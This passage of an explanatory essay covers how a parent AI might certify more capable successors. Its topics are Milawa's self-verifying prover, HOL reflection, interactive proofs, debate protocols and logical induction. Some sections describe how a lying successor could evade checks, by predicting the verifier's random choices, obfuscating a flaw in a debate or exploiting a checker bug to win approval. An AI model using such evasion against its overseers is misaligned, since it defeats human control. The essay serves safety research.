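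Löb's theorem can also make length-limited programs do things one wouldn't expect from their code. Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* discusses programs that cooperate with each other if they find a sufficiently short proof that the other will cooperate. If p(k) is "two copies with limit k cooperate", the programs' code makes the theorem's assumption true. Two copies therefore cooperate for large enough k, rather than waiting for each other forever. For the same reason, a length limit doesn't stop a program that only hands over to a copy of itself from being approved, once k is large enough.

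## Theorem provers that approve their own replacements

The theorem prover Milawa can replace its own proof checker, and it verifies a proof about each new checker before switching to it. Jared Davis built Milawa as a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin and described it in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009). He wanted to establish in advance that a useful theorem prover can be trusted, so that nobody would have to check its proofs step by step. Milawa starts with a checker simple enough for people to inspect and, over ten replacements, works up to one that searches for proofs itself.

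### The first checker and the switch

Milawa's logic deals with natural numbers, symbols and ordered pairs, which are enough to represent lists, formulas and proofs. Users can define recursive functions as long as they prove that the functions always terminate. These functions are also Lisp programs, so Milawa can prove theorems about a proof checker written in Lisp.

The first checker, Level 1, accepts only proofs that spell out every step with the primitive rules of the logic. It takes up the first 800 of the 1,700 lines in Milawa's kernel, the code that decides what counts as a theorem. The rest mainly processes commands, and one of these, "switch", replaces the current checker with a new one. The kernel carries out the switch only if it has already accepted a proof of this statement, called the fidelity claim:

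For every x that the new checker accepts, Level 1 accepts some proof p with the same conclusion as x.

The current checker verifies the proof of this claim, but the claim always refers to Level 1. Later checkers must therefore meet the same standard as the second one.

Level 1 has no rule for going from "A or B" to "B or A", for example, but it can make the change by combining two other rules. One allows "not A, or A" as a line in any proof. The other, called cut, goes from "A or B" and "not A, or C" to "B or C". With A in place of C, the result is "B or A". Level 2 accepts the change as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts of this kind.

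To justify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function that takes a proof of "A or B" and extends it to a Level 1 proof of "B or A". He then proved that the output is always a properly formed proof, has the right conclusion and is accepted by Level 1. Given a function like this for each shortcut, every Level 2 proof has a Level 1 counterpart, by induction. Milawa never has to write out the counterpart, because the fidelity claim requires only that one exists.

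### Proof sizes and running times

Before anyone had reason to trust Level 11, Davis used it to find the proofs of fidelity for all the levels. He then had the system translate them so that Level 1 could check a proof about Level 2, Level 2 could check a proof about Level 3, and so on. The most capable checker produced the evidence for its own reliability, yet trusting it requires trusting only Level 1. But Davis had first worked out a detailed plan of the proof in ACL2, an established theorem prover that Milawa resembles, and Milawa's proof follows that plan almost lemma for lemma.

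Milawa needed the intermediate levels because proofs in primitive steps are so long. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) compares the levels on one moderately difficult proof about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions. Proof size is in millions of ordered pairs, the units from which Milawa builds a proof.

| Level | What it adds | Time to build (seconds) | Size (millions) | Time to check (seconds) |
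|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules | Failed with over 25 GB allocated | – | – |
| 2 | Propositional shortcuts | 6,238 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 2,879 | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 2,279 | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 7 | Splitting a goal into cases | 768 | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | Simple rewriting | 167 | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting | 65 | 58 | 457 |
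| 11 | All remaining proof methods | 8 | 27 | 163 |

Building and checking this proof takes about ten and a half hours at Level 2 and under three minutes at Level 11. The speedup varies by proof, because a level that is good at splitting cases does little to speed up a proof that is mostly rewriting.

The proof of fidelity for Level 2 takes up 1.7 GB, although about 80% of its definitions and theorems come from general libraries that later levels also use. The proofs for all the levels contain 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 GB. In 2009 Davis checked the full set on three computers, which took 13.8, 19.8 and 31.2 hours. This check only has to be done once. Milawa's fidelity proofs cover accepted proofs of every length, whereas a finite consistency certificate has to grow with the length of the proofs it covers.

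A parent could avoid fidelity proofs by passing every step of the successor's reasoning through a small kernel as it happens. This is per-conclusion certification. Several major theorem provers work this way, and Davis acknowledges that the extra computation is often not prohibitive. His method is most useful when writing out the primitive steps would take too much time or memory, as it did at Level 1.

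### Why Löb's theorem does not stop Milawa

The fidelity claim covers everything the new checker will ever accept. Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out because the claim never states that the conclusions are true. With □₁ for "Level 1 can prove" and □₂ for "Level 2 can prove", Milawa has to prove

□₂φ → □₁φ,

and not □₁φ → φ, which is the reflection principle. Payor's bot avoids the obstacle in a similar way, by proving that a proof will exist without proving that it will be correct.

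Every checker in the sequence works in the same logic and has to meet the same standard, so Milawa could go on replacing its checker indefinitely. However, no replacement can prove anything that Level 1 could not have proved with enough time and memory. If the supplier switched from Level 1 to Level 11, it could find proofs for many more numbers in a day, but it could not justify a new primality test whose proof of correctness requires stronger axioms.

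Milawa still relies on a form of reflection, which Davis built into the kernel. When Level 2 accepts a proof of φ, there are grounds to conclude that a Level 1 proof of φ exists, and the kernel then records φ itself as a theorem. Nothing in the logic proves that this step is safe.

Letting a kernel switch to any checker it proves faithful would not be safe in every consistent theory. If T is a consistent theory, adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent" leaves it consistent, by Gödel's second theorem, but the new theory proves that every formula has a proof. A kernel reasoning in this theory could therefore prove that a checker that accepts everything is faithful, and after the switch it would accept 0 = S0. Safety requires that whenever the logic proves that a proof exists, one does exist, and consistency does not guarantee this. Davis met the requirement with a conventional written argument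 that Milawa's logic is sound.

Milawa also never replaces the kernel's command loop, so it can change how it checks proofs but not the rule for when a new checker may take over.

### A proof down to the machine code

Magnus Myreen, who had been verifying Lisp systems at Cambridge, later worked with Davis to replace the written argument with a machine-checked one. They used HOL4, a theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL), in which "for every" can range over functions and sets as well as individual objects.

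Davis and Myreen proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's code follows the logic, and that the software running this code executes it correctly. That software is usually the weakest point. A small kernel may have a few hundred or a few thousand lines, but it runs on a language system whose source code is typically 15 to 50 MB. Davis and Myreen wrote a much smaller system, Jitawa, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code. Running all of Milawa's replacements on Jitawa takes five days, about eight times as long as on a standard Lisp system.

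Davis and Myreen's final theorem states that, for any input, Milawa on Jitawa either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems. It covers every checker that anyone could install with the switch command, so it certifies the whole chain of successors at once. The theorem would also hold for a program that always stopped with an error, just as a gate that rejects every successor is sound. They showed that Milawa is not such a program by running the full sequence of replacements without an error.

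The work on Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. It uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel: an omission in a table of functions and a failure to reject certain malformed definitions. Neither seems to have allowed a false theorem, but many people had read the kernel carefully without noticing them, even though it was designed to be obviously correct.

### Checkers for stronger theories

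HOL is strong enough to prove Milawa's logic sound, but it cannot prove its own logic sound. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) explains that the theorems of Tarski and Gödel prevent HOL from defining its own truth or proving its own consistency. Harrison came as close as Gödel's theorem allows by using HOL Light, a theorem prover with a kernel of about 400 lines, to verify a detailed model of that kernel.

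Harrison therefore proved two related results. In ordinary HOL, he proved the consistency of HOL without its axiom of infinity, which provides an infinite set. To prove the consistency of full HOL, he added an axiom stating that a much larger collection exists, too large to reach by repeatedly forming the set of all subsets. The two proofs are otherwise the same. His model left out the mechanisms for defining new constants and types, which Ramana Kumar and colleagues added later.

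This allows a chain of two handovers. A parent with the additional axiom can certify a successor that uses ordinary HOL, and that successor can certify one that uses HOL without the axiom of infinity. The last would be a poor choice for the supplier, because HOL cannot construct the natural numbers without an infinite set.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) developed a reflection principle for HOL by constructing a model of the logic inside HOL itself. They call the modeled copy inner HOL and the logic used to reason about it outer HOL. Drawing conclusions in outer HOL from inner HOL's proofs requires assuming that a sufficiently large type exists. Fallenstein and Kumar tried to make this assumption match one from set theory, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that cannot be reached from smaller sets by taking all their subsets or by combining fewer than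 that many of them. Set theorists routinely study such cardinals, but the standard axioms, if consistent, cannot prove that they exist.

Kumar and Fallenstein wanted to use this principle in a self-modifying agent, and *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (2017) describes their progress. The agent would run in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can inspect, build and reprogram one another. Like the agent that Fallenstein and Soares had studied, it would follow an untrusted component's suggestions only after checking a proof. The challenge was to have the agent turn itself into a provably safe agent with the same design.

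By 2017 they had formalised Botworld, designed the agent and proved part of its correctness. They had not finished Candle, a self-verifying theorem prover that the agent would need, or the library for model polymorphism, their alternative to a countdown of weaker and weaker theories. The running time of their existing reflection library also grew faster than the number of definitions. This was a serious problem because the agent's proofs had to include a copy of Botworld, the agent's goals and the machinery for reflection. They estimated that a working agent would take four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. The estimate suggests the design is feasible, but the agent had not yet rewritten itself.

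### A language model that proposes axioms

*climber*, a small project from 2026, strengthens a theory by adding new axioms from a language model. It uses Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The model proposes an axiom scheme and a Lean proof that every instance is true. If Lean accepts the proof, *climber* adds the scheme to the theory. A general theorem, also proved in Lean, guarantees that any theory built this way derives only true formulas.

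The starting theory, T₀, is extremely simple. Its formulas consist of atoms such as p and q, the contradiction ⊥, implications, and statements of the form prov φ, which mean "T₀ derives φ". It has one rule, which goes from φ and φ → ψ to ψ, and three axiom schemes:

- φ → (ψ → φ)
- (φ → (ψ → χ)) → ((φ → ψ) → (φ → χ))
- ⊥ → φ

The first example is Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. It is true in ordinary logic, but T₀ cannot derive it. To show this, *climber* uses three truth values, which can be written 0, ½ and 1. An implication a → b has value 1 if a is at most b, and otherwise has the value of b. All of T₀'s axioms then have value 1, and its rule leads only from formulas with value 1 to others with value 1. If p is ½ and q is 0:

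1. p → q has value 0.
2. (p → q) → p has value 1.
3. ((p → q) → p) → p has value ½.

So T₀ does not derive Peirce's law. The proof that the law is true has two cases. If p is true, the law holds because its conclusion is p. If p is false, then p → q is true, so the law's premise, (p → q) → p, is false and the law holds. Lean verifies this proof, and the extended theory T₁ has every instance of the law as an axiom.

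The second example adds a reflection principle:

1. The proposed scheme is prov φ → φ, for every formula φ.
2. Its certificate is a proof in Lean that everything T₀ derives is true. The proof checks the axioms and then the rule.
3. Once Lean has accepted the scheme, the extended theory has the instance prov ⊥ → ⊥, which is Con(T₀).
4. T₀ itself cannot derive Con(T₀). None of its axioms concerns prov in particular, so the three-valued test may give prov ⊥ any value. If the value is 1, then prov ⊥ → ⊥ has value 0.

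Step 4 is much easier to prove than Gödel's theorem. T₀ fails to prove its own consistency because it treats prov ⊥ as an arbitrary atom, not because a proof would make it inconsistent. It contains no arithmetic and cannot represent its own proofs, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it either. The project's documentation describes it as the "propositional, one-rung skeleton" of a progression of theories. Going further would require a separate prov for each theory in the sequence, a change the documentation estimates at about 50 lines. The richer hierarchies that logicians study would need more work.

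In the automated version, the language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 by default) gets three rounds and may retry once if Lean reports an error. Typical runs add Peirce's law, ((φ → q) → φ) → φ, along with ((φ → ⊥) → ⊥) → φ and ((φ → ⊥) → φ) → φ. Once Peirce's law is in the theory, the other two add nothing, since the first follows from Peirce's law and ⊥ → φ, and the second is Peirce's law with ⊥ in place of q. The gate still accepts them because it checks whether a proposal is sound, not whether it makes the theory stronger.

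All the certificates are proofs in Lean, so the theory can never grow beyond what can be justified in Lean. In particular, no accepted extension could prove Lean's logic consistent unless that logic is inconsistent. The design resembles a parent at a high level of the reflection hierarchy certifying successors at lower levels. The successors can move up towards the parent's level, but the parent's theory stays fixed.

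### What remains trusted

These proofs reduce the amount of software that a parent has to trust, but some always remains. Davis and Myreen list what could still go wrong with Milawa. HOL4 might have a bug, or the compiler, operating system or computer that ran it might have made an error. Their model of the processor might not match real processors. The operating system might fail to protect Milawa from other programs. A definition might also be wrong, so that the theorem is true but doesn't mean what its authors intended. *Verified Proof Checking*, from the CakeML verified compiler project, gives much the same list for its own checkers.

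The trusted part of *climber* includes Lean's kernel and the script that passes proposals to it. Lean accepts a file that uses the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, with only a warning, so a script like this has to reject such files itself. Lean's logic also rests on strong assumptions. Logicians have proved it consistent, assuming that set theory with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals is consistent.

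Running the same check on different machines helps catch hardware faults. Davis recommends computers from different factories and with different designs, so that they are less likely to share a flaw. Every machine would still repeat a mistake in the checker's code.

Harrison describes a "robust view" on which such mistakes matter little in practice. On this view, bugs in theorem provers do occur but are unlikely to produce convincing proofs of the results people care about, and errors in the specification are more likely. This is reasonable when the user is a mathematician who wants a correct proof and would notice a strange one, but less reassuring when a capable program is searching for any input that will get its successor approved. If a bug in the checker lets through a contradiction, every fidelity claim can be proved in a few lines, and a sufficiently thorough search might find such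 a proof.

A parent could guard against this by requiring several independently written checkers to accept the same certificate. Provers in the HOL family can already exchange proofs this way, but Davis and Myreen reported in 2015 that the method worked poorly for proofs with tens of thousands of lines of script.

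## Interactive proofs: a weak checker questions a strong successor

A parent normally has to read a whole certificate, so one that is too long to read is useless to it. An interactive proof replaces most of the reading with questions. The forum post *Can an agent use interactive proofs to check the alignment of succesors?* suggests that a program A could build a more powerful program B, let B propose actions, and require B to convince it of each one through an interactive proof. A could then confirm that a proposal is good even if A could never have found it. A reply noted that Paul Christiano had already explored this framing. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) also recommends probabilistic proofs, for a rapid succession of increasingly powerful systems.

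Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, as did László Babai separately. Here the successor is the prover, which may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The parent is the verifier, which flips coins and runs in time polynomial in the length of the claim. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and any prover must have only a small probability, called the cheating chance, of convincing it of a false one.

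### Checking a sum with three random numbers

Most of these protocols build on the sum-check protocol of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, illustrates it with the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

The successor claims that the values of g add up to 12 when each variable runs through 0 and 1. The parent could add up these eight values itself, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ values.

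Let all the arithmetic be modulo 101, so that only remainders after division by 101 count. Because 101 is prime, two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d of the 101 possible values. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The successor adds up g over x₂ and x₃ but leaves x₁ open, and sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1. The parent puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 and 11, which add up to 12. It then picks a random number, say 2, where the polynomial has the value 69.
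2. The successor now has to show that g adds up to 69 when x₁ = 2. It leaves x₂ open and sends 34 + X. The values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which add up to 69. The parent picks 3, where the value is 37.
3. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the successor sends 16 + 5X. The values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 21, which add up to 37. The parent picks 6, where the value is 46.
4. The parent calculates g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 itself, and accepts.

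Suppose the successor claims that the sum is 13. The true first polynomial gives 12, so the successor has to send a different one, such as 8X³ + 3X + 1. This passes the check, because 1 + 12 = 13. But its value at 2 is 71, and the true sum there is 69, so the successor must now defend another false claim. It can then send 34 + 3X and 16 + 11X, which also pass their checks. The last polynomial equals 82 at 6, but the parent calculates 46 and rejects the claim.

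A lie survives only if a false polynomial and the true one agree at the number the parent happens to pick. In the first round, where the polynomials are cubic, they can agree at three numbers at most. In each later round they can agree at one. The cheating chance is therefore at most

3/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 5/101,

or about 5%. Ten independent runs reduce it to (5/101)¹⁰, about one in 11 trillion. A larger modulus is a cheaper way to get the same protection. Thaler notes that practical systems often use between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and with 2¹²⁸ of them a single run has a cheating chance of at most 1.5 × 10⁻³⁸.

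This bound holds however capable the successor is, because it depends only on at how many points two different polynomials can agree. But the checker needs random numbers that the successor can't predict. If the successor could predict that the first number would be 2, it could send a false polynomial that has the correct value, 69, at 2, and answer truthfully from then on.

### From sums to claims about programs

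To use sum-check on a logical formula, the parent and successor turn the formula into a polynomial. "y and z" becomes yz, "y or z" becomes y + z − yz, and "not y" becomes 1 − y. The polynomial agrees with the formula when every variable is 0 or 1, and it is also defined for other values, which the random questions use.

Suppose a formula gives 1 for each 40-bit input on which some component of the prime supplier fails, and 0 for every other input. Then the component never fails exactly when the formula's values add up to 0. (The modulus has to be larger than 2⁴⁰, or a nonzero number of failures could leave a remainder of 0.) So one conversation can settle a claim about every input of a given length.

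If the formula contains 1,000 occurrences of variables, trying all the inputs takes about 10¹⁵ steps, or 13 days at a billion steps a second. With the protocol, the parent needs 40 rounds and a few thousand arithmetic operations. By Thaler's bound, the successor may need about 10¹⁸ operations, or 35 years at the same speed. So the protocol moves the work to the successor and may increase it a thousandfold, which is reasonable only if the successor has far more computing power than its parent.

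### Which claims are within reach, and who pays

Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists call this class PSPACE and call the class of problems with interactive proofs IP, and they write the result as IP = PSPACE. One problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game that ends after a limited number of moves.

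A verifier can check more claims with two provers who can't communicate than with one. It can ask them related questions, and because neither knows what the other was asked, they have a harder time keeping a lie consistent. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that this method works for every claim in NEXP, the class of claims that have a proof of at most exponential length which a program can check in exponential time. An example is "T proves φ in at most N symbols", with N written in digits. The verifier's time is polynomial in the length of φ and the number of digits in N, although the proof may have N symbols.

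In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues showed that the verifier can check any claim in RE if the two provers also share entangled quantum particles. RE is the class of claims that a program can confirm by a search that ends if the claim is true. This result, known as MIP* = RE, covers claims such as "this program halts" and "T proves φ", with no limit on the length of the proof. The verifier still can't confirm in general that a program never halts.

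| Protocol | Claims covered | Verifier's time | Honest prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prover | PSPACE | Polynomial in the claim's length | Exponential in known protocols |
| Two separated provers | NEXP | Polynomial in the claim's length | At least exponential in general, and possibly much more to find the proof |
| Two provers with entanglement | RE | Polynomial in the claim's length | No computable limit |
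| Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum | Computations by circuits with few layers | Roughly the input's length plus the number of layers | Polynomial in the circuit's size |

Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, says in a forum comment on MIP* = RE that the provers have to do unbounded work while the verifier's work stays polynomial. No physical successor can do unbounded work. The last row of the table matters most for a parent AI.

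Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed their protocol for a prover that runs in polynomial time. It treats the computation as a circuit with layers running from the input to the output. The successor states the output, and a sum-check reduces this to a claim about the layer below. This repeats for each layer until the only remaining claim is about the input, which the parent can read. If a circuit has 10¹² gates in 10,000 layers, the parent's work is on the order of 10,000 × log₂ 10¹², or about 400,000 operations, plus reading the input.

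The saving disappears if each step depends on the one before, because the circuit then has as many layers as the computation has steps. Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum later found protocols for computations that take many steps but use little memory. With these protocols, the parent's time depends mostly on how much memory the computation uses.

### Short proofs of long computations

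If a T-proof is too long for the parent to read, it would help if the successor could show, in a short message, that it has one. According to ZKProof (2020), an initiative to standardise proofs of this kind, there is strong evidence that no interactive proof can do this in general. Cryptography makes it possible, but with a weaker guarantee. The successor commits to its data with a short code that it can't later match to different data, then answers random questions about the data. The result is called an argument, and its guarantee is weaker because convincing arguments for false claims exist, though finding one should take more computing power than anybody has.

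Sum-check protects the parent even from a successor with unlimited computing power, but an argument protects it only as long as the successor can't break the cryptography. That is an uncomfortable assumption to make about a more capable successor, because a much better mathematician might discover a new method of attack.

Arguments can also cover a whole chain of successors. In 2008 Paul Valiant proposed incrementally verifiable computation, in which each stage of a long computation comes with a short proof that every stage so far was correct. Suppose every handover has to pass a fixed gate. The tenth program would come with a proof of this statement:

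There is a ninth program with a valid proof of its own, and the gate approved the tenth program as its replacement.

Anyone who checks this proof has indirectly checked all ten handovers, and checking the proof for the millionth program takes no longer. The proof shows that the gate ran correctly each time, but not that the gate was a good one. If the gate relied on benchmark scores, all its mistakes would be passed on and the proofs would still be valid.

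The chain also needs stronger assumptions than a single argument. A valid proof has to show that the successor had the earlier proof, because in an argument system the existence of a valid proof doesn't establish that the statement is true. Security analyses therefore assume that anyone who produces a valid proof knows the data behind it, and that one could extract this data. For a long chain, the extraction has to be repeated back through every generation, and in the standard analysis the computing time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of generations. Practical systems assume that no attack exploits this gap in the analysis.

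The other difficulty is the prover's work. Thaler recalls that direct implementations of the early theory would have taken the prover trillions of years even for very short computations. By 2023 he described general-purpose systems as "somewhat costly", especially for the prover. *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* notes that sum-check underlies the short arguments with the fastest known provers, whose work often grows only in proportion to the number of terms in the sum. The constant factor still matters. If proving took 10,000 times as much work as computing, a successor that reasoned for an hour would need 14 months on the same hardware to prove that its reasoning was correct. A parent might accept that delay for a handover, but is unlikely to accept it for every action.

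### When the claim needs human judgement

The sum-check protocol ends with the parent calculating g(2, 3, 6). This last step fails if the computation consults a person, because a person can judge whether a clause in a contract is fair but can't say what the judgement would be if the clause had the value 6. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that may consult a black box, which is something that answers questions but whose workings are hidden.

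The difficulty goes away if the judge is a program whose code both sides know, because the successor can include the parent's evaluation routine in the computation and prove what the parent would conclude after a year of computation. For human judges, the usual remedy is a debate between two provers.

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge decides between them after looking at only a small part of the dispute. In their version the honest side might need exponential time. Doubly-efficient debate reduces this to little more than the time needed to solve the problem. Suppose the problem takes T steps, some of which ask for a human judgement:

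1. Debater A writes out all T steps.
2. Debater B names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

Each debater can also question separate copies of its opponent, none of which know what the others have said. This makes it hard for a debater to change its answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side always wins, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The debaters need time proportional to T log T. The judge needs time proportional to log T times the length of a question, and the number of human judgements is constant.

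Human judges disagree with one another, so another version of the protocol allows for random answers. For example, A might review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leave one out, and estimate that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, human raters examine that study, and A wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

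This version requires that the probability of the final answer change by less than K percentage points if no judgement's probability changes by more than one point. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with T. The right side is guaranteed only at least a 3/5 chance of winning, but repeating the debate can raise that chance.

Proving that the number of judgements is constant doesn't by itself show that a debate is practical, because the constant can be large. The published protocol draws 192d² log 100 samples of the disputed step, where d is 150K. For K = 1, that is about 20 million judgements if the logarithm is natural. The proof was probably not written to keep this number low, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different constants.

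The main condition is that A can write out its reasoning in steps that people could check if they had enough time. The protocol doesn't help a successor that reaches a correct answer but can't write out its reasoning in such steps.

### Hiding a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of computing time, so an earlier form of debate lets A divide its argument into a few large claims and B choose one to examine. The prime supplier example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. B can run a fast test and be practically certain that the number is composite, but it can't find the factor, so it doesn't know which interval to examine. If it picks one that contains no factor, A divides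 that interval again and everything A says from then on is true, so B doesn't expose the false claim.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), B only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw. A then has to pick a part where B's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and in the last round a human judgement replaces B's estimates.

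In the example, B can give each interval a 1 in 10 chance of containing the factor. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so the interval it picks probably doesn't contain it. B's estimate is then off by only a tenth, and after the next division by only a hundredth. Because A's reward is proportional to B's error, A gets almost nothing.

An honest A also needs protection, because B could cast doubt on a good argument by lowering many estimates slightly. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for a fixed number ρ. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

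If the argument is stable and A can answer every question that it raises, an honest A can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels, whatever B does. If A is right only a fraction p of the time, some B can hold its average earnings to

p/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The margin η can be as small as one likes, but B's size grows with 1/η² and with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

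The stability condition seriously restricts debate about mathematical proofs. A proof is valid only if both halves are, so ρ is at least 2, and dividing a trillion-line proof down to single lines takes 40 levels. The difference in reward between honest and dishonest play is therefore on the order of 1/2⁴⁰. Detecting it would take around a trillion debates, which is no better than reading every line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might support mathematical claims with machine-checked proofs and reserve debate for claims that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence.

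The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't certify any particular answer. The proof shows that a suitable B exists, but constructing it requires the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find B. Three additional authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem, and the July 2026 version has the new definition.

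### One successor and random spot checks

Both forms of debate need a second system as capable as the first, with a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic. A parent would have to build two successors and prevent them from cooperating against it. The paper shows that one successor is enough if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judgements are wrong.

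Suppose the successor's conclusion depends on 10,000 human judgements and survives errors in up to 5% of them. The successor commits to a list of all the questions and answers, and proves cryptographically that they lead to the conclusion. The parent then picks 40 entries at random and asks people those questions. If more than 5% of the answers are false, the chance that all 40 look right is less than 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With 120 entries it is about 0.2%. The number of spot checks depends on the tolerated error rate, ε, so a list of ten million judgements needs no more of them.

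Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no such protocol can work for every computation, because the parent has to check every answer when the result depends on all of them. Chen and colleagues expect that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, can make many tasks robust. They haven't tested this, and they leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

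### What the parent learns from winning answers

The forum proposal certifies each conclusion separately, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle. The parent needs only a general theorem about polynomials, which it can prove once and use for every claim.

Interactive proofs work most directly for claims about finite computations, such as "these values add up to 12". For other claims, the successor may only be able to show that a T-proof of φ exists, and a parent that hasn't read the proof needs the reflection principle to conclude φ. A certificate for bounded reflection would let the parent draw that conclusion for proofs of up to n symbols, and the successor would then have to supply only a short argument for each proof. Even then, the parent would know only that φ is very probably true, so a parent that acts solely on proofs in T could not use the result.

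The parent also needs an exact statement of the claim it is checking. Someone has to turn a claim like "this action is good" into a statement about a sum or a circuit, or submit it to a judge and accept the conditions that come with debate or spot checks. Chen and colleagues note that even their protocols assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the time to run it. They leave open what to do about tasks for which nobody has such a description.

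In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study a more flexible arrangement in which both sides are neural networks and a limited verifier learns to question stronger, untrusted provers. The verifier might learn useful questions about claims that nobody has formalised. But the bound of 5/101 comes from algebra, and learned questions don't automatically have such a bound.

The forum post assumes an all-powerful prover, but a real successor may be right about things it cannot prove. Deep Blue chose excellent moves but could not show that they were the best. To prove that a move wins, it would have had to account for every possible reply, which was far beyond its computing power. A parent that insisted on such a proof would have rejected nearly all of its moves. The parent could instead ask for proof of something easier, such as that Deep Blue had searched a certain number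 of moves ahead and chosen the move with the highest score. Deep Blue could supply that proof, but the parent would still have to decide whether a high score is a good reason to make the move.

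## Trust by probability instead of proof

A parent that can act on what is very probably true, as well as on what it has proved, doesn't need the reflection principle. It needs a rule for how far to rely on a successor's probabilities. The natural rule is to adopt them:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) = p) = p.

If the parent learned that its later self would assign probability p to φ, it would assign p to φ today. Suppose the prime supplier is 60% confident that its quick test is correct for every 300-digit number. If it learned that it would be 99% confident after another month of calculation, it should be 99% confident now, even without knowing what the calculation will show.

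### Where Löb's theorem breaks down

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The usual derivation requires that a system that proves "φ implies ψ" and φ also proves ψ. But if a reasoner assigns 95% to each of those premises, this guarantees only 90% for ψ, and further steps can lose more. The derivation also requires that when a system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. But a reasoner whose probability for φ is just above 95% may be unable to tell whether that probability is above or below 95%.

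Probabilistic reasoning also avoids the problem with 91. A consistent T can't prove "if T proves that 91 is prime, then 91 is prime", but a probabilistic reasoner can follow the corresponding rule by assigning a tiny probability to the event that it will later think 91 is prime. Predicting what it will assign on a particular day doesn't require a proof that T is consistent, because the assignment is the result of a finite calculation.

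Exact trust is still impossible because it fails for sentences such as "tomorrow I will assign this sentence a probability below 50%". If the reasoner learned that tomorrow's probability would be exactly 50%, the rule would require it to assign 50% today. But a probability of 50% tomorrow would make the sentence false, so the right probability today would be 0.

### A market in mathematical claims

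*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) obtains an approximate form of this trust from a model of a stock market. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, P_n(φ), is the price at which anyone can buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

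Each trader is a program that produces a strategy every day for buying and selling shares. The strategy can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. An efficient trader computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible on a given day if it would occur under some assignment of true and false that the theorems published by then don't rule out.

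Suppose the price of "97 is prime" stays at 60 cents forever. A trader can buy one share a day, risking a limited amount until the proof appears and gaining 40 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit without knowing whether φ is true. If "φ" and "not φ" together cost 90 cents, buying both guarantees a gain of 10 cents.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

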